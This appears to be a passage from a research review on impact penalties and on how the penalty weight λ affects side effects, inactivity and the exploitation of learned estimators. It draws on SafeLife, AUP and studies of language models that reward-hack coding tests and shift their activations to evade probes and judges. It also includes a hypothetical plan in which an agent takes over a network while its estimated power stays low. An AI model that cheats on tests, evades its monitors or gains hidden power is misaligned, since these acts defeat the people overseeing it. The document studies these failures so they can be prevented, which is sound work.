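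In the test on unseen goals, the AUP agent beat an agent with no penalty on 78% of 1,000 random goals in the crate world, and its average lead across all the goals was 15.6 points. In the other world it won on only 49%, with an average lead of 1.2 points and a median slightly below zero. The researchers were unsure why the results differed between the two worlds. When the new goal was to complete the task without the side effect, AUP led by 472 and 495 points. When the goal instead rewarded the side effect, AUP trailed by only 2 and 20 points.

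A variant with a signed penalty chose the same policies as AUP in both worlds. This is surprising because trapping the crate shortens the route to the goal and puts many states out of reach, so it should score better on both the task reward and the signed penalty. Turner and colleagues don't explain why the variant avoided it. The test used exact values and one small λ, so it can't show whether a signed penalty is safe when the estimates contain errors.

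### A penalty with nothing to estimate

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a larger test. Its game takes place on a board of cells that follow Conway's Game of Life, in which a cell lives or dies depending on how many of its eight neighbours are alive. The agent earns reward by creating cells in blue squares or removing red cells. Green patterns don't affect its reward, but they are fragile, and a careless agent destroys them. Some levels also contain spawners, which emit yellow cells at random throughout the level.

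Wainwright and Eckersley measured side effects by comparing the cells after each run with how they would have been if the agent had never acted. In training, they used a simpler penalty instead. The agent lost λ for each cell that changed from its starting state and got λ back if it restored the cell. The penalty excluded the agent's own cell and its goal cells. The environment supplied the exact number of changed cells, so there was no estimator to exploit. They raised λ gradually to its final value during training, then tested each agent ten times on each of 100 fixed levels.

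The figures below are for removing red cells on levels with spawners. The last two columns give the disruption to green and yellow patterns relative to its maximum.

| Final λ | Share of task completed | Green side effects | Yellow side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

At λ = 0.5, the score in the last column was 0.91. Even an agent that left the yellow cells alone would score about 0.1, because the patterns are random. The agent learned to destroy the yellow patterns because every yellow cell that appears on an empty square counts as a change from the start. At λ = 1.5, the agent did almost nothing.

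The penalty counted every cell correctly here, but it measured the wrong thing. The result still resembles the switch to plan C in the example, because an independent measure of damage gets ten times worse when the designers raise λ. A rise in side effects at a higher λ therefore does not prove that an agent is exploiting its estimator. The choice of independent measure also matters, because an evaluator who checked only the green cells would have recorded a small improvement between λ = 0 and λ = 0.5.

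The penalty also discouraged the agent from finishing a level. At λ = 0.5, the agent still removed most of the red cells, but the average episode length rose from 131 steps to 988, close to the limit of 1,000. Wainwright and Eckersley explain that spawners cause large penalties soon after a new level begins, so the agent has a reason not to move on. The random penalties also obscure the task reward during training.

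In a navigation task, where the agent only had to find the exit, even a small penalty weight λ hurt performance. Agents completed 64% of levels with no penalty, 6.7% at λ = 0.1, and 3.4% at λ = 0.2. The penalty didn't reduce average damage to green patterns, which was 0.62 with no penalty, 0.65 at λ = 0.1, and 0.75 at λ = 0.2, although these scores varied widely between levels.

### The benchmark sweep

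Partnership on AI's *SafeLife*, a public benchmark from the non-profit where Wainwright and Eckersley worked, combines performance and safety in one score:

score = 75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects

Reward is the percentage of the available reward that the agent earned. A perfect agent scores nearly 100, practised humans score in the low to mid 90s, and an agent that does nothing scores 0.

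*Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, published by the experiment-tracking company Weights & Biases, describes a sweep over λ on three of the benchmark's tasks. In the pattern-creation task, some agents earned a moderately high reward and others had few side effects, but none did both. Every agent had a negative score, so an agent that did nothing would have scored higher.

Pattern removal was easier, and the agents usually had positive scores. While λ was small, its exact value made little difference. Once λ reached about 0.35, performance quickly dropped, and side effects soon fell to nearly zero because the agent had stopped attempting the task. No value of λ improved safety without a collapse in performance, and over a short range of values both safety and performance got worse.

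In the navigation tasks, no value of λ produced safe behaviour. Larger penalties usually reduced side effects, but agents still did substantial damage, and none reliably learned to walk through the robust yellow patterns and avoid the fragile green ones. The researchers also varied the discount factor, which had much less effect than λ.

Weights & Biases does not name the penalty in this sweep. It was probably the one built into the benchmark's training code, which Partnership on AI describes as penalising any change in the environment. If so, the agents faced a hard trade-off even without estimation error. Partnership on AI also warns that too large a coefficient can make an agent abandon its task or destroy the spawners to stop the board from changing.

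The lack of a good middle range may be mostly due to this choice of penalty, which Partnership on AI itself called "not a good way to measure side effects". Wainwright and Eckersley's earlier results support this explanation, because they include levels without spawners. Applying the benchmark formula to their averages, and counting only damage to green cells, gives these scores:

| Task | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1.0 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2.0 |
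|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, no spawners | 26 | 33 | 36 | 24 | 31 |
| Removal, with spawners | 23 | 7 | 2 | −1 | not tested |
| Creation, no spawners | −21 | −19 | −5 | −6 | −5 |
| Creation, with spawners | −15 | −15 | −24 | −12 | not tested |

Without spawners, a moderate penalty helped on both tasks, and Wainwright and Eckersley also judged λ = 1 a good compromise. With spawners, which change the board without the agent, the removal score fell at every increase in λ. The penalty therefore had a useful middle range only when the agent caused all the changes on the board. The creation agents did worse than an inactive agent at every λ, with or without spawners.

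### AUP in SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, replaced the count of changed cells with a learned AUP penalty. SafeLife has far too many states for a table of Q-values, so they trained neural networks in three stages:

1. For 100,000 steps, the agent acts at random. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input, learns to summarise each view of the board as a single number. This number becomes the auxiliary reward.
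2. For the next million steps, another network learns the Q-values for that reward.
3. For the last 3.9 million steps, the researchers freeze the Q-network and train a new agent on the AUP reward. They raise λ linearly from 0.001 to 0.1.

The schedule lets the agent learn the task before the penalty matters much. The researchers explain that if the penalty for side effects is too large, the agent has no time to adapt its policy and chooses inaction to escape it.

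"Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments" compares attainable utility preservation (AUP) with an agent trained by the same algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), on the task reward alone. It also includes an agent trained with an exact penalty on changed cells, much like Wainwright and Eckersley's.

| Task | AUP's reward, compared with PPO | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | Agent with the exact penalty |
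|---|---|---|---|
| Creation, few green cells | Higher | 28% | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Removal, easy levels | Similar | About 75% | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Creation, more green cells | Lower | 63% | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Creation, with spawners | 111% | 39% | Usually no reward |

The learned penalty did best on the levels with spawners, where the exact penalty was useless. Apparently, estimating a suitable quantity can work better than exactly counting an unsuitable one. AUP sometimes earned more reward than PPO, and Turner and colleagues suspect this was because the penalty happened to guide the agent's learning.

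AUP reduced side effects much less when the agent trained on many levels. The researchers normally trained and tested each agent on the same eight levels. In a follow-up experiment on the easiest creation task, AUP cut side effects by 48% with this setup, less than the reduction in the table. When every episode used a new level, it cut them by only 22%. The researchers suggest that a single number can't properly summarise so many levels, which would make the auxiliary reward noisier and harder to learn.

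#### Raising λ

The follow-up experiment also tested four final values of λ. Disturbing one green pattern adds about 4 to the side-effect score. The last column divides side effects by reward, to distinguish careful agents from inactive ones.

| Final λ | Reward | Side-effect score | Side effects per 10 units of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty (PPO) | 31.4 | 4.25 | 1.35 |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 | 0.71 |
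| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.00 | none earned |

Raising the penalty weight from 0 to 0.1 made the agent more careful, since it earned almost the same reward with about half the damage. Further increases mostly made it less active. Between 0.1 and 1, side effects fell by 84% but reward fell by 90%, so the agent did more damage per unit of reward. At 5, it stopped moving entirely, as expected when the no-op is the only action certain to incur no penalty.

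Side effects fell with each increase in λ. This is some evidence against exploitation in this experiment, because an agent that exploited the estimator more as λ rose might have caused more side effects. But the score covers only green cells, and the agent could have gained abilities while leaving those cells intact. Turner later added in the forum post *Attainable Utility Preservation* that effects far from the agent, such as across the world, may not show up in its auxiliary values at all. The agent in SafeLife acts only on adjacent cells, so the game barely tests for such effects.

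#### More auxiliary goals and a poorer estimator

Adding auxiliary goals lowered the agent's reward without consistently reducing its side effects. With one goal, the agent got a reward of 30.9 and a side-effect score of 2.19. With four goals, its reward fell to 9.6 and its side-effect score rose to 3.77. With eight, it got almost no reward but still had a side-effect score of 1.27. An agent that does nothing scores 0 for side effects, so these agents were still acting. In the grid worlds, by contrast, extra goals had reduced side effects without harming performance.

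Turner and colleagues were surprised by the result and could not explain it. Some of the additional Q-networks may have been inaccurate, and their errors may have penalised useful actions more than destructive ones. Such a penalty would lower the reward without protecting the green cells. But the experiment included no check of the Q-networks' accuracy, and several other training faults could have the same effect.

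The researchers also varied how many numbers the autoencoder used to summarise the board. More numbers made the auxiliary rewards harder to learn, and side effects tended to increase. With 16 training levels, for example, the side-effect score was 2.89 for one number and 4.25 for sixteen, while PPO scored 4.45. If the estimates did get worse, this suggests that a poor estimator makes the penalty less effective. But ordinary noise in the estimates could also have this effect, so the result doesn't establish that the agent exploited errors. It also doesn't show the effect of changing the final penalty weight, because λ ended at 0.1 in every run.

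A reviewer of *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS objected that nobody could separate the effect of a more detailed auxiliary reward from the effect of approximating it badly. The reviewer also noted that a larger penalty weight, λ, sometimes went with more side effects in the submitted version, and asked for the results to be checked. In the published version, side effects fall steadily as λ rises from 0.1 to 5.

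Another reviewer asked whether an agent trained for longer could "overfit" the auxiliary reward and cause more side effects, which is close to asking whether training would eventually find plans like C. This could happen in this setup, because the Q-network stays frozen while the new agent may reach boards unlike any the network learned from. The published experiments stop after five or six million steps, so they do not answer the question.

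### What the researchers did not measure

To detect exploitation directly, researchers would have to compare the estimated and true attainable utilities for the states the agent chooses as λ rises. A growing gap, with errors that increasingly lower the agent's estimated penalty, would be good evidence of exploitation. None of these experiments includes that comparison.

| Experiment | Source of the penalty | Coefficients | Compared estimates with true values as λ rose? |
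|---|---|---|---|
| AUP in grid worlds | Learned table | 0.67 by default, with a sweep to both sides of 1 | No |
| Krakovna and colleagues' penalties | Learned from observed transitions | Eight, from 0.1 to 300 | No |
| AUP with exact attainable utilities | Policy iteration | 0.01 | No estimates to compare |
| Wainwright and Eckersley's penalty | Exact count of changed cells | 0 to 2 | No estimates to compare |
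| Weights & Biases sweep | Probably the same kind of count | A range that includes 0.35 | Probably no estimates to compare |
| AUP in SafeLife | Frozen neural network | 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5 | No |

The experiments therefore support two parts of the argument, that a small λ lets agents cause side effects that help with the task and that a large λ makes agents inactive. The experiments can't show whether a large λ also leads agents to exploit errors in the penalty estimate, because the studies with exact penalties had no such errors and those with learned penalties didn't measure them.

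The missing comparison between learned and exact attainable utilities at each λ would be easy to make in the grid worlds, because Turner and colleagues learned the utilities for the crate world in one study and computed them exactly in another. Finding no sign that the agent exploits estimation errors would be only weakly reassuring, because a world with a few dozen states offers few plans that an estimator could misjudge after thousands of episodes of exploration.

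SafeLife offers more such plans, but its boards are too large to solve exactly. Researchers could instead train a new Q-network for the same auxiliary reward on the boards that a trained agent reaches, then check whether the new network assigns a larger penalty to the agent's actions than the frozen one did. If the difference grew with λ, even while the green cells stayed intact, the agents would probably be exploiting errors in the frozen network.

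## Experiments that vary the weight on a learned penalty

The experiments in this section trained language models with penalties for cheating on a task, or for giving answers that a reward model is unsure about. None of them penalised power, so they are evidence only about whether training exploits errors in a learned penalty, and how much this depends on λ. Unlike in the impact-penalty sweeps, the researchers compared a learned penalty with separately judged behaviour, so we can see when a low penalty stopped indicating good behaviour.

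Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, to solve programming problems. The agent can see some of the tests its program must pass, so it can cheat by satisfying those tests without solving the problem. Each attempt earns

R − λψ

where R is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, and ψ is a detector's score for cheating, between 0 and 1. At λ = 10, a program that the detector is certain is a cheat loses ten times the reward for passing.

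As an independent measure, another language model, GPT-5.4, judged the passing programs using their output on hidden tests. GPT-5.4 had also labelled most of the detectors' training examples, so the judge and the detectors may share some blind spots. A human annotator agreed with 97% of a sample of 305 labels from the original dataset.

### Raising λ with the same detector

Two of the detectors read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The activation detector reads them while the model writes its program. The self-report detector feeds the finished program back to the model, followed by a question about whether the model answered truthfully and a fixed answer of "Yes". It then reads the activations at that "Yes".

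Jiang and colleagues tested their widest range of λ on a mixture of ordinary problems and problems whose visible tests accept only a wrong answer, so no honest program can pass them. The table gives results on new problems with correct tests, averaged over the first 120 training steps. It reports cheating as a share of passing programs and honest passes as a share of all attempts.

| λ | Activation detector: cheating | Activation detector: honest passes | Self-report detector: cheating | Self-report detector: honest passes |
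|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6% | 8.2% | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% | 52.5% | 17.3% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% | 38.8% | 20.7% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% | 4.4% | 28.5% |

A larger λ helped with both detectors. The failures at small λ can be explained without estimation error, because cheating was worth the penalty. At λ = 1, the activation detector gave cheating passes an average score of 0.89 and failed attempts 0.05, so a cheating pass earned 0.11 and an honest failure earned −0.05. On a problem that no honest program can pass, cheating earns more until λ exceeds 1/(0.89 − 0.05) = 1.19. The self-report detector gave average scores of 0.67 and 0.13, so with that detector λ would have to exceed about 1.85.

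This arithmetic doesn't explain all the results. At λ = 0.5, the activation detector penalised cheating more heavily than the self-report detector did, yet the agents trained with it cheated more, and Jiang and colleagues have no explanation. At λ = 1, longer training eliminated cheating in the six runs with the activation detector but left it at 51% of passes with the self-report detector.

Once λ was well above the switching value, its exact size mattered little for a good detector. On solvable problems, a version of the activation detector trained on better labels held cheating to 3.0% at λ = 2 and 1.5% at λ = 10, with honest passes at about 31% at both. The results for the self-report detector at λ = 2 are less clear, because Jiang and colleagues give a cheating share of 15.5% over eight runs in their main results and 2.8% over four runs in an appendix.

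Another experiment tested the self-report penalty on a simpler coding task with a different model, Qwen3.5-4B. Without the penalty, seven of ten runs ended in cheating and two stopped solving anything. At λ = 10, two runs ended in cheating, one stopped solving anything, and seven produced honest work. The average share of problems on which the program passed every test rose from about 1% to 29%. This figure comes from running the programs, so it doesn't depend on another language model's judgment.

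### Different detectors at λ = 10

The clearest case of exploitation involved a detector that scores a program by the words and word pairs in its text. On new problems of the kind used in this training, it had an AUC of 0.967, compared with 0.997 for the activation detector. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a cheating program a higher score than an honest one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

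Both penalties used λ = 10. During steps 21 to 120, 5.6% of passing programs in training were cheats when the penalty came from the text detector, compared with 2.2% when it came from the activation detector. During steps 121 to 240, the share rose to 46% with the text detector and fell to 1.5% with the activation detector. The text detector's AUC on programs from agents trained against it fell to between 0.13 and 0.18, so it usually gave cheating programs lower scores than honest ones. Of 344 cheating programs from this period, it scored 339 below 0.5. The activation detector, which was not used to train these agents, flagged 96% of the 344.

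This closely resembles plan C, because the estimated penalty was low while an independent measure was high. The length of training also matters, because an experiment that stopped at 120 steps would have found a small difference between the detectors and missed most of the exploitation.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The cheating was concentrated in a few of the eight runs, and the 95% interval for the text detector's late AUC is 0.08 to 0.78. Cheating was less common on new problems, at 13% to 14% of passing programs. Jiang and colleagues also compare the 344 cheating programs with 1,233 honest passes from the same period, which would make the share 22% rather than 46%. The difference may come from how the runs were weighted.

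A third detector makes it harder to blame the coefficient. It uses 22 simple features of the code and tests, and its AUC before training was 0.973, barely higher than the text detector's. Yet at λ = 10 it kept cheating to 1.2% of passes over steps 140 to 240, and its AUC on programs from the agents trained against it was 0.98. Two detectors with almost the same initial accuracy and the same λ led to very different behaviour. The detectors differed in how easily training could find programs they misjudged, which an accuracy test on old examples doesn't measure.

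Jiang and colleagues did not train against the text detector at any other λ. Their result shows that training can lead a model to exploit a learned penalty when λ is large, but it does not show that a smaller λ would have prevented this.

### When honest work incurs the penalty

A detector can also fail by giving honest programs high scores. At λ = 10, the original self-report detector kept cheating rare, but the share of attempts with an empty program rose from 41% at step 120 to 74% at step 240 and 90% at step 360. Honest passes fell from 18.5% to 2.2%, while with the activation detector they fell only from 24.3% to 21.8%.

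Between steps 61 and 120, the self-report penalty on an honest passing program averaged 1.99. Passing was worth 1, so honest success earned about −1 after the penalty. An agent could do better by submitting nothing if the detector gave an empty file a low score. The activation detector's penalty averaged 0.05. The collapse therefore looks like inaction caused by overestimates, although individual runs varied widely.

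The self-report detector's error was tolerable at λ = 2 but stopped most of the work at λ = 10. At λ = 2, the detector eventually gave honest passing programs an average score of 0.37, so the penalty was about 0.75 and honest success still earned a net reward. Honest passes averaged 16.8% over steps 260 to 360, compared with about 6% at λ = 10.

Improving the detector also solved the problem. When Jiang and colleagues refitted it on more complete labels and kept λ at 10, honest passes averaged 26.2% over the same late period, and cheating was 0.5% of passes. Another remedy was to penalize only the part of a score above 0.5, so that honest programs with low scores received no penalty. With the original detector, this kept honest passes at 17.1%, but cheating rose from 0.6% to 5.2%, with a wide interval.

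### Penalising or discarding flagged answers

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on another set of programming problems. The agent received a reward of 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, but a loophole let it collect the reward for passing without a correct solution. The environment recorded each use of the loophole exactly, so this independent measure involved almost no estimation.

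They ran each set-up ten times. A run counted as a failure if cheating answers came to outnumber correct ones, or if the agent's success rate fell below half of what it had been before training. The detector was either a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, or a larger language model acting as a judge. They tried penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 times the reward for a correct answer, which correspond to λ = 1.5, 3 and 6, and compared three ways of using a detector's score:

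- a proportional penalty, which grows with the score
- a thresholded penalty, which charges a fixed amount for any answer above a cut-off
- screening, which discards flagged answers from training without penalising them

The lightest penalties did nothing to prevent cheating. Agents learned to use the loophole despite the occasional penalty, without first learning to avoid detection. Heavier penalties were more effective. To compare the set-ups, Wong and colleagues divided the average penalty by the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps, before cheating began. This ratio correlated with reward hacking at −0.65. But a more sensitive detector can also raise the ratio, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of the coefficient λ.

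With the heaviest proportional penalty, weighted at twice the correctness reward, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers. Proportional penalties lower the reward for almost every answer, and at this weight the average penalty was close to the reward for a correct solution. Before a typical collapse, most of an agent's answers to a problem earned a negative reward, but a few useless answers escaped the penalty. Training then reinforced the useless answers because they earned a higher reward than the others, just as Li and Shi's method can reinforce the least active of several failed attempts.

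These collapses can resemble both inaction and exploitation. The agents did no useful work, like an agent following plan N, but in runs with a probe their activations had also changed in ways that lowered the probe's score. Wong and colleagues therefore count these collapses as evasion. Collapse was rare, occurring in 12 of 670 runs, and not all of those runs involved a detector.

Screening with a probe stopped training from changing the activations to suit the detector, but agents could still cheat in ways the probe already missed. Screening with a judge brought no benefit. Even screening with exact labels failed to prevent cheating in four of ten runs. It removed every successful cheat but left in failed attempts to cheat and correct answers that also used the loophole. Training could still reinforce both kinds of answer, and discarding an answer gives the agent no direct reason to avoid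 it. The labels were accurate for what they measured, so the problem was the choice of measure.

In a medical-advice task, the agent could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. Screening worked better when combined with a more sensitive probe and easier questions. Together, the three changes cut such agreement by 22.4 percentage points, about as much as removing the loophole did. A similar combination reduced invented facts in short biographies by only 9 points, and screening itself made that result slightly worse.

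### Random errors and exploitable errors

Wong and colleagues also built artificial detectors by randomly flipping some of the exact labels, so the errors followed no pattern that an agent could learn during training. Artificial detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed cheating at least as well as real probes and judges that had equal or higher accuracy before training. Agents trained with the artificial detectors also solved at least as many problems.

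The effect of random errors is easy to calculate. Suppose the detector is right with probability a, an honest attempt succeeds with probability p, and every flagged answer loses λ. Cheating earns 3.5 − aλ on average. An honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3p − (1 − a)λ. Honesty therefore pays better when

λ > 3(1 − p) / (2a − 1)

Wong and colleagues put the success rate at about 35% when cheating takes hold. At that rate, with a 90% accurate detector, the penalty weight λ must exceed 2.44 for honest attempts to earn more than cheating. Their standard penalty of 3 is enough, since cheating then earns 0.8 and an honest attempt earns 1.25. With a 70% accurate detector, λ must exceed 4.88. At 50% accuracy, no λ works, because the detector flags honest answers as often as cheating ones.

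A larger coefficient can therefore compensate for random errors, as long as the detector is better than chance. It can't reliably compensate for errors that the agent can learn to exploit, because the detector becomes less accurate as the agent changes during training. The text detector in Jiang and colleagues' experiment began with a high AUC and ended well below 0.5. At that level, a larger penalty favours cheating over honest success.

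The formula also shows why easier problems help. An honest attempt plays the same role here as plan B, and it succeeds more often on easier problems. On Wong and colleagues' hardest set, the model's initial success rate was 20%, so λ would have to exceed 3 with a 90% accurate detector. On their easiest set, the initial rate was 49%, which lowers the threshold to 1.9. Easier problems did reduce cheating, both with and without a detector. Without one, all runs on the hardest set ended in cheating, compared with 60% on the easiest.

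### Measuring the errors as training proceeds

Wong and colleagues came close to making the comparison that the impact-penalty experiments lacked. They ran the same answers through the original model and the trained model, and compared the probe's scores. Because the answers were the same, any difference in scores came from changes in the model's activations. If the probe gives the trained model a lower score for the same behaviour, that is a new error in the agent's favour.

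In every run with a probe penalty, the agent first learned to cheat in ways that the probe already scored too low. Its activations shifted only later, once cheating was common, and this shift created new errors by lowering the scores further. The shift tended to be larger when the penalty made up more of the reward, but the correlation was weak (−0.24) and again combined the effects of λ, sensitivity and the form of the penalty.

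New errors can appear even when the agent behaves well. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the agent never took up cheating, but the probe initially flagged about 60% of its answers. Training gradually shifted the activations until the probe flagged almost none. This removed the false alarms, but it also cut the probe's detection rate on a separate set of known cheating answers from 89% to 48%. A designer who looked only at the agent's behaviour and the falling penalty would have seen no problem.

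A language model used as an independent measure may miss much of the behaviour that training produces to satisfy another language model acting as judge. On the first three runs with a judge penalty, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. Judges that seemed equally accurate beforehand lost different amounts of accuracy during training, with more capable ones generally losing less.

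### Penalising uncertainty

A different kind of penalty makes an agent avoid answers whose reward is uncertain. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained a reward model on pairs of answers that people had ranked. For each answer, the model produces a mean reward μ and a standard deviation σ instead of a single score. The agent receives r − λu, where r is the mean reward, u is an estimate of uncertainty, and λ is the weight on the penalty.

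They calculate u by comparing the answer's reward distribution with those of other recent answers. The overlap between two distributions is

√[2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)] × exp[−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²))]

and u is the average overlap. Two identical distributions have an overlap of 1, and distributions that are far apart have an overlap close to 0. The largest possible penalty is therefore λ.

The penalty can add to the advantage of an answer that the reward model overrates. Suppose recent answers all have a mean reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that another answer with the same figures has u = 1. If the reward model wrongly gives an answer a mean of 4, its u is only e^−2, or 0.14. At λ = 10, that answer gains 4 in reward and avoids 8.6 of penalty. If the agent began to give many such answers, they would soon fill the list of recent answers, and the overlap would rise again. The formula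 may therefore limit how long an agent can benefit, but it doesn't guarantee that the most overrated answers look uncertain.

Sun and colleagues checked that their uncertainty estimate responds sensibly when averaged over whole datasets. The average rose as they reversed more of the human rankings, up to half of them, and it was higher for unfamiliar subjects such as law and mathematics than for ordinary chat. These averages don't show whether the estimate can identify the individual answers that the reward model overrates.

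The agent's win rate with an ordinary reward model peaked at around step 600 and then declined. With the uncertainty penalty, it improved for longer and reached a higher peak. The penalty may have helped, but the two agents also had different reward models, so the improvement can't be attributed to λ alone.

### Separating λ from the quality of the estimator

The studies below use different tasks, models and measures, so results can be compared only within each study. The penalty weights from Wong and colleagues are multiples of the reward for a correct answer.

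| Study | Weight | Estimator | Penalised score | Independently judged behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 0.5, 1 and 10 | Activation detector | Much higher for cheating than for honest passes | Cheating in 81%, 30% and 3% of passes |
| Jiang and colleagues | 10 | Text detector | Usually lower for cheating late in training | Cheating in 46% of late training passes |
| Jiang and colleagues | 10 | 22 code features | Almost always higher for cheating | Cheating in 1.2% of passes |
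| Jiang and colleagues | 10 | Original self-report detector | Penalty of about 2 on honest passes | 90% of attempts empty by step 360 |
| Wong and colleagues | 0.5, 1 and 2 | Probes and judges | Training often found or created underestimates | Less cheating with stronger penalties |
| Wong and colleagues | 2, proportional | Probe | Near zero after a typical collapse | 40% of runs collapsed |
| Wong and colleagues | 1 | Artificial detectors with random errors | No pattern to exploit | At least as little cheating as with similar real detectors |
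| Sun and colleagues | Penalty compared with an ordinary reward model | Overlap of reward distributions | Lower reward for answers rated uncertain | Higher peak win rate, reached later |

Jiang and colleagues isolated the effect of the penalty's weight, λ, by varying it while keeping the detector and problems the same. They isolated the effect of the detector by comparing detectors with λ fixed at 10. Wong and colleagues also varied the weight separately, and their artificial detectors show the effect of random errors at a fixed weight. Sun and colleagues' comparison does not isolate the effect of either the weight or the detector.

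Testing whether a larger λ makes exploitation worse would require training against the same exploitable detector at several values of λ, all high enough to deter detected cheating. Jiang and colleagues' results with a refitted activation detector hint at such an effect. On solvable problems at λ = 2, the detector's AUC on the agents' own programs stayed at 1.00 during the first 120 steps, while at λ = 10 it fell from 0.999 to 0.94. The 0.94 figure is based on only 36 cheating programs, and its interval runs from 0.79 to 1.00.

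## Caps, schedules and adaptive multipliers

Designers have to choose λ before they know which errors their estimator makes. They can start it high and lower it, start it low and raise it, cap it, or let an algorithm adjust it during training. All of these methods can lead the agent to plan B if the estimates are accurate, but most can lead it to plan C when that plan is available.

### Lowering the coefficient until the agent acts

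The usual advice is to start with a high λ and lower it until the agent is useful. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this is safe, because nobody knows how fast to reduce λ. The designers might spend a million steps in the range where the AI does nothing, then skip the useful range in a single step and land in the dangerous one.

Lindner and colleagues add that with steps of a fixed size, this jump might happen every time, and that other common ways of tuning such a number have the same problem. Without plan C, the agent in the example chooses plan B when λ is between 0.5 and 3. Lowering λ in steps of 3 can skip that range, for example by going from 3.4, where the agent does nothing, to 0.4, where it takes over the network. Halving λ each time avoids this, because the top of the range is six times the bottom.

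No step size helps if λ has no safe range, which Armstrong and Levinstein consider the more serious objection. People might notice that the AI had acted, talk about it, and change AI research or economic policy as a result. If the AI can predict such effects, it must either do nothing or have a large impact. Instead of lowering λ, they suggest leaving the effect that the designers want out of the penalty. For example, the penalty could ignore the content of the AI's message and cover only the AI's other effects. The message could still be dangerous, and a high λ would still multiply any errors in the estimates of the other effects.

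With plan C available, lowering λ from above 10 takes the agent through the plans in this order:

| λ | Chosen plan | Task reward | Estimated power | True power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | N | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | C | 5 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 3 | C | 5 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 1.5 | C | 5 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 0.75 | C | 5 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 0.375 | A | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Designers who stop at the first useful plan stop at λ = 6, where the agent controls the scheduler. If they notice this and keep halving λ, they skip plan B, which the agent now chooses only when λ is between 0.5 and 0.667. To be sure of reaching that range, they would have to lower λ by no more than 25% at a time.

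Raising λ never raises the estimated power of the chosen plan, so lowering λ never reduces it. Designers who lower λ therefore see the agent choose plans in order of increasing estimated power. Underestimating a plan's power moves it earlier in this order, which is why lowering λ from a high value, the cautious direction, leads to the misjudged plan first.

### A buffer between good plans and catastrophes

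TurnTrout asks how far designers can lower the penalty weight λ after the agent has chosen a satisfactory plan before it might choose a catastrophic one. He works with the allowance R = 1/λ, which rises as λ falls. The plans are α-buffered if the lowest R at which the agent could choose a catastrophic plan is at least 1 + α times the R by which it will have chosen a satisfactory one. With plans A, B and N, the agent switches to the satisfactory plan B at R = 1/3 and to the catastrophic plan A at R = 2. The second value is six times the first, so α is 5.

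TurnTrout's theorem gives a guarantee without a full list of plans. Suppose utility lies between 0 and 1, every catastrophe has an impact of at least I\_cat, and no satisfactory plan that the agent might choose has an impact above I\_sat. Let u\_high and u\_low be the utilities of the best and worst satisfactory plans. The plans are α-buffered if

(I\_cat / I\_sat) × (u\_high − u\_low) ≥ 1 + α

A catastrophe can gain at most 1 unit of utility over doing nothing, so the agent won't choose one until R reaches I\_cat. The best satisfactory plan has at least u\_high − u\_low more utility than any plan below the satisfactory range, and at most I\_sat more impact, so it beats all of those plans once R exceeds I\_sat / (u\_high − u\_low). Dividing the first threshold by the second gives the left-hand side.

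In TurnTrout's example, catastrophes have at least 10 times the impact of satisfactory plans, and the utilities of satisfactory plans span a range of 0.3. The left-hand side is 10 × 0.3 = 3, and α is one less than that, or 2. A tighter version of the theorem also uses the utility of the worst satisfactory plan. If that utility is 0.4, the left-hand side becomes (10 − 1) × 0.3/(1 − 0.4) = 4.5. TurnTrout calls this 4.5-buffering, although α is 3.5 by his own definition.

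The agent responds to estimated impact, so the theorem needs a lower bound on the estimated impact of every catastrophe. If the estimator puts one catastrophe's impact at a third of its true value, the impact ratio for that plan falls from 10 to 3.33, and the left-hand side of the condition falls from 3 to 1. No positive α then satisfies the condition, so the guarantee no longer holds. The tighter version leaves a margin of 17%, which disappears if the underestimate is slightly worse.

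In the data-processing example, the estimator puts plan C's power at one eighteenth of its true value. The agent first chooses plan C, which is catastrophic, at an allowance of R = 0.1. It doesn't choose plan B, the good plan, until R = 1.5, which is fifteen times as large.

TurnTrout accepts that designers will have to estimate the impact ratio informally. He warns that the buffer is relative, so a team that starts at R = 1 may already be past it. He suggests starting with R equal to the impact of making one paperclip and raising it by that amount each time. Equal steps in R produce smaller and smaller steps in λ. For example, R values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 give λ values of 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5. This largely answers the objection to fixed steps if the buffer exists, but the impact of a paperclip is also an estimate, and if it is too high, the steps will be too large.

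### Raising the coefficient during training

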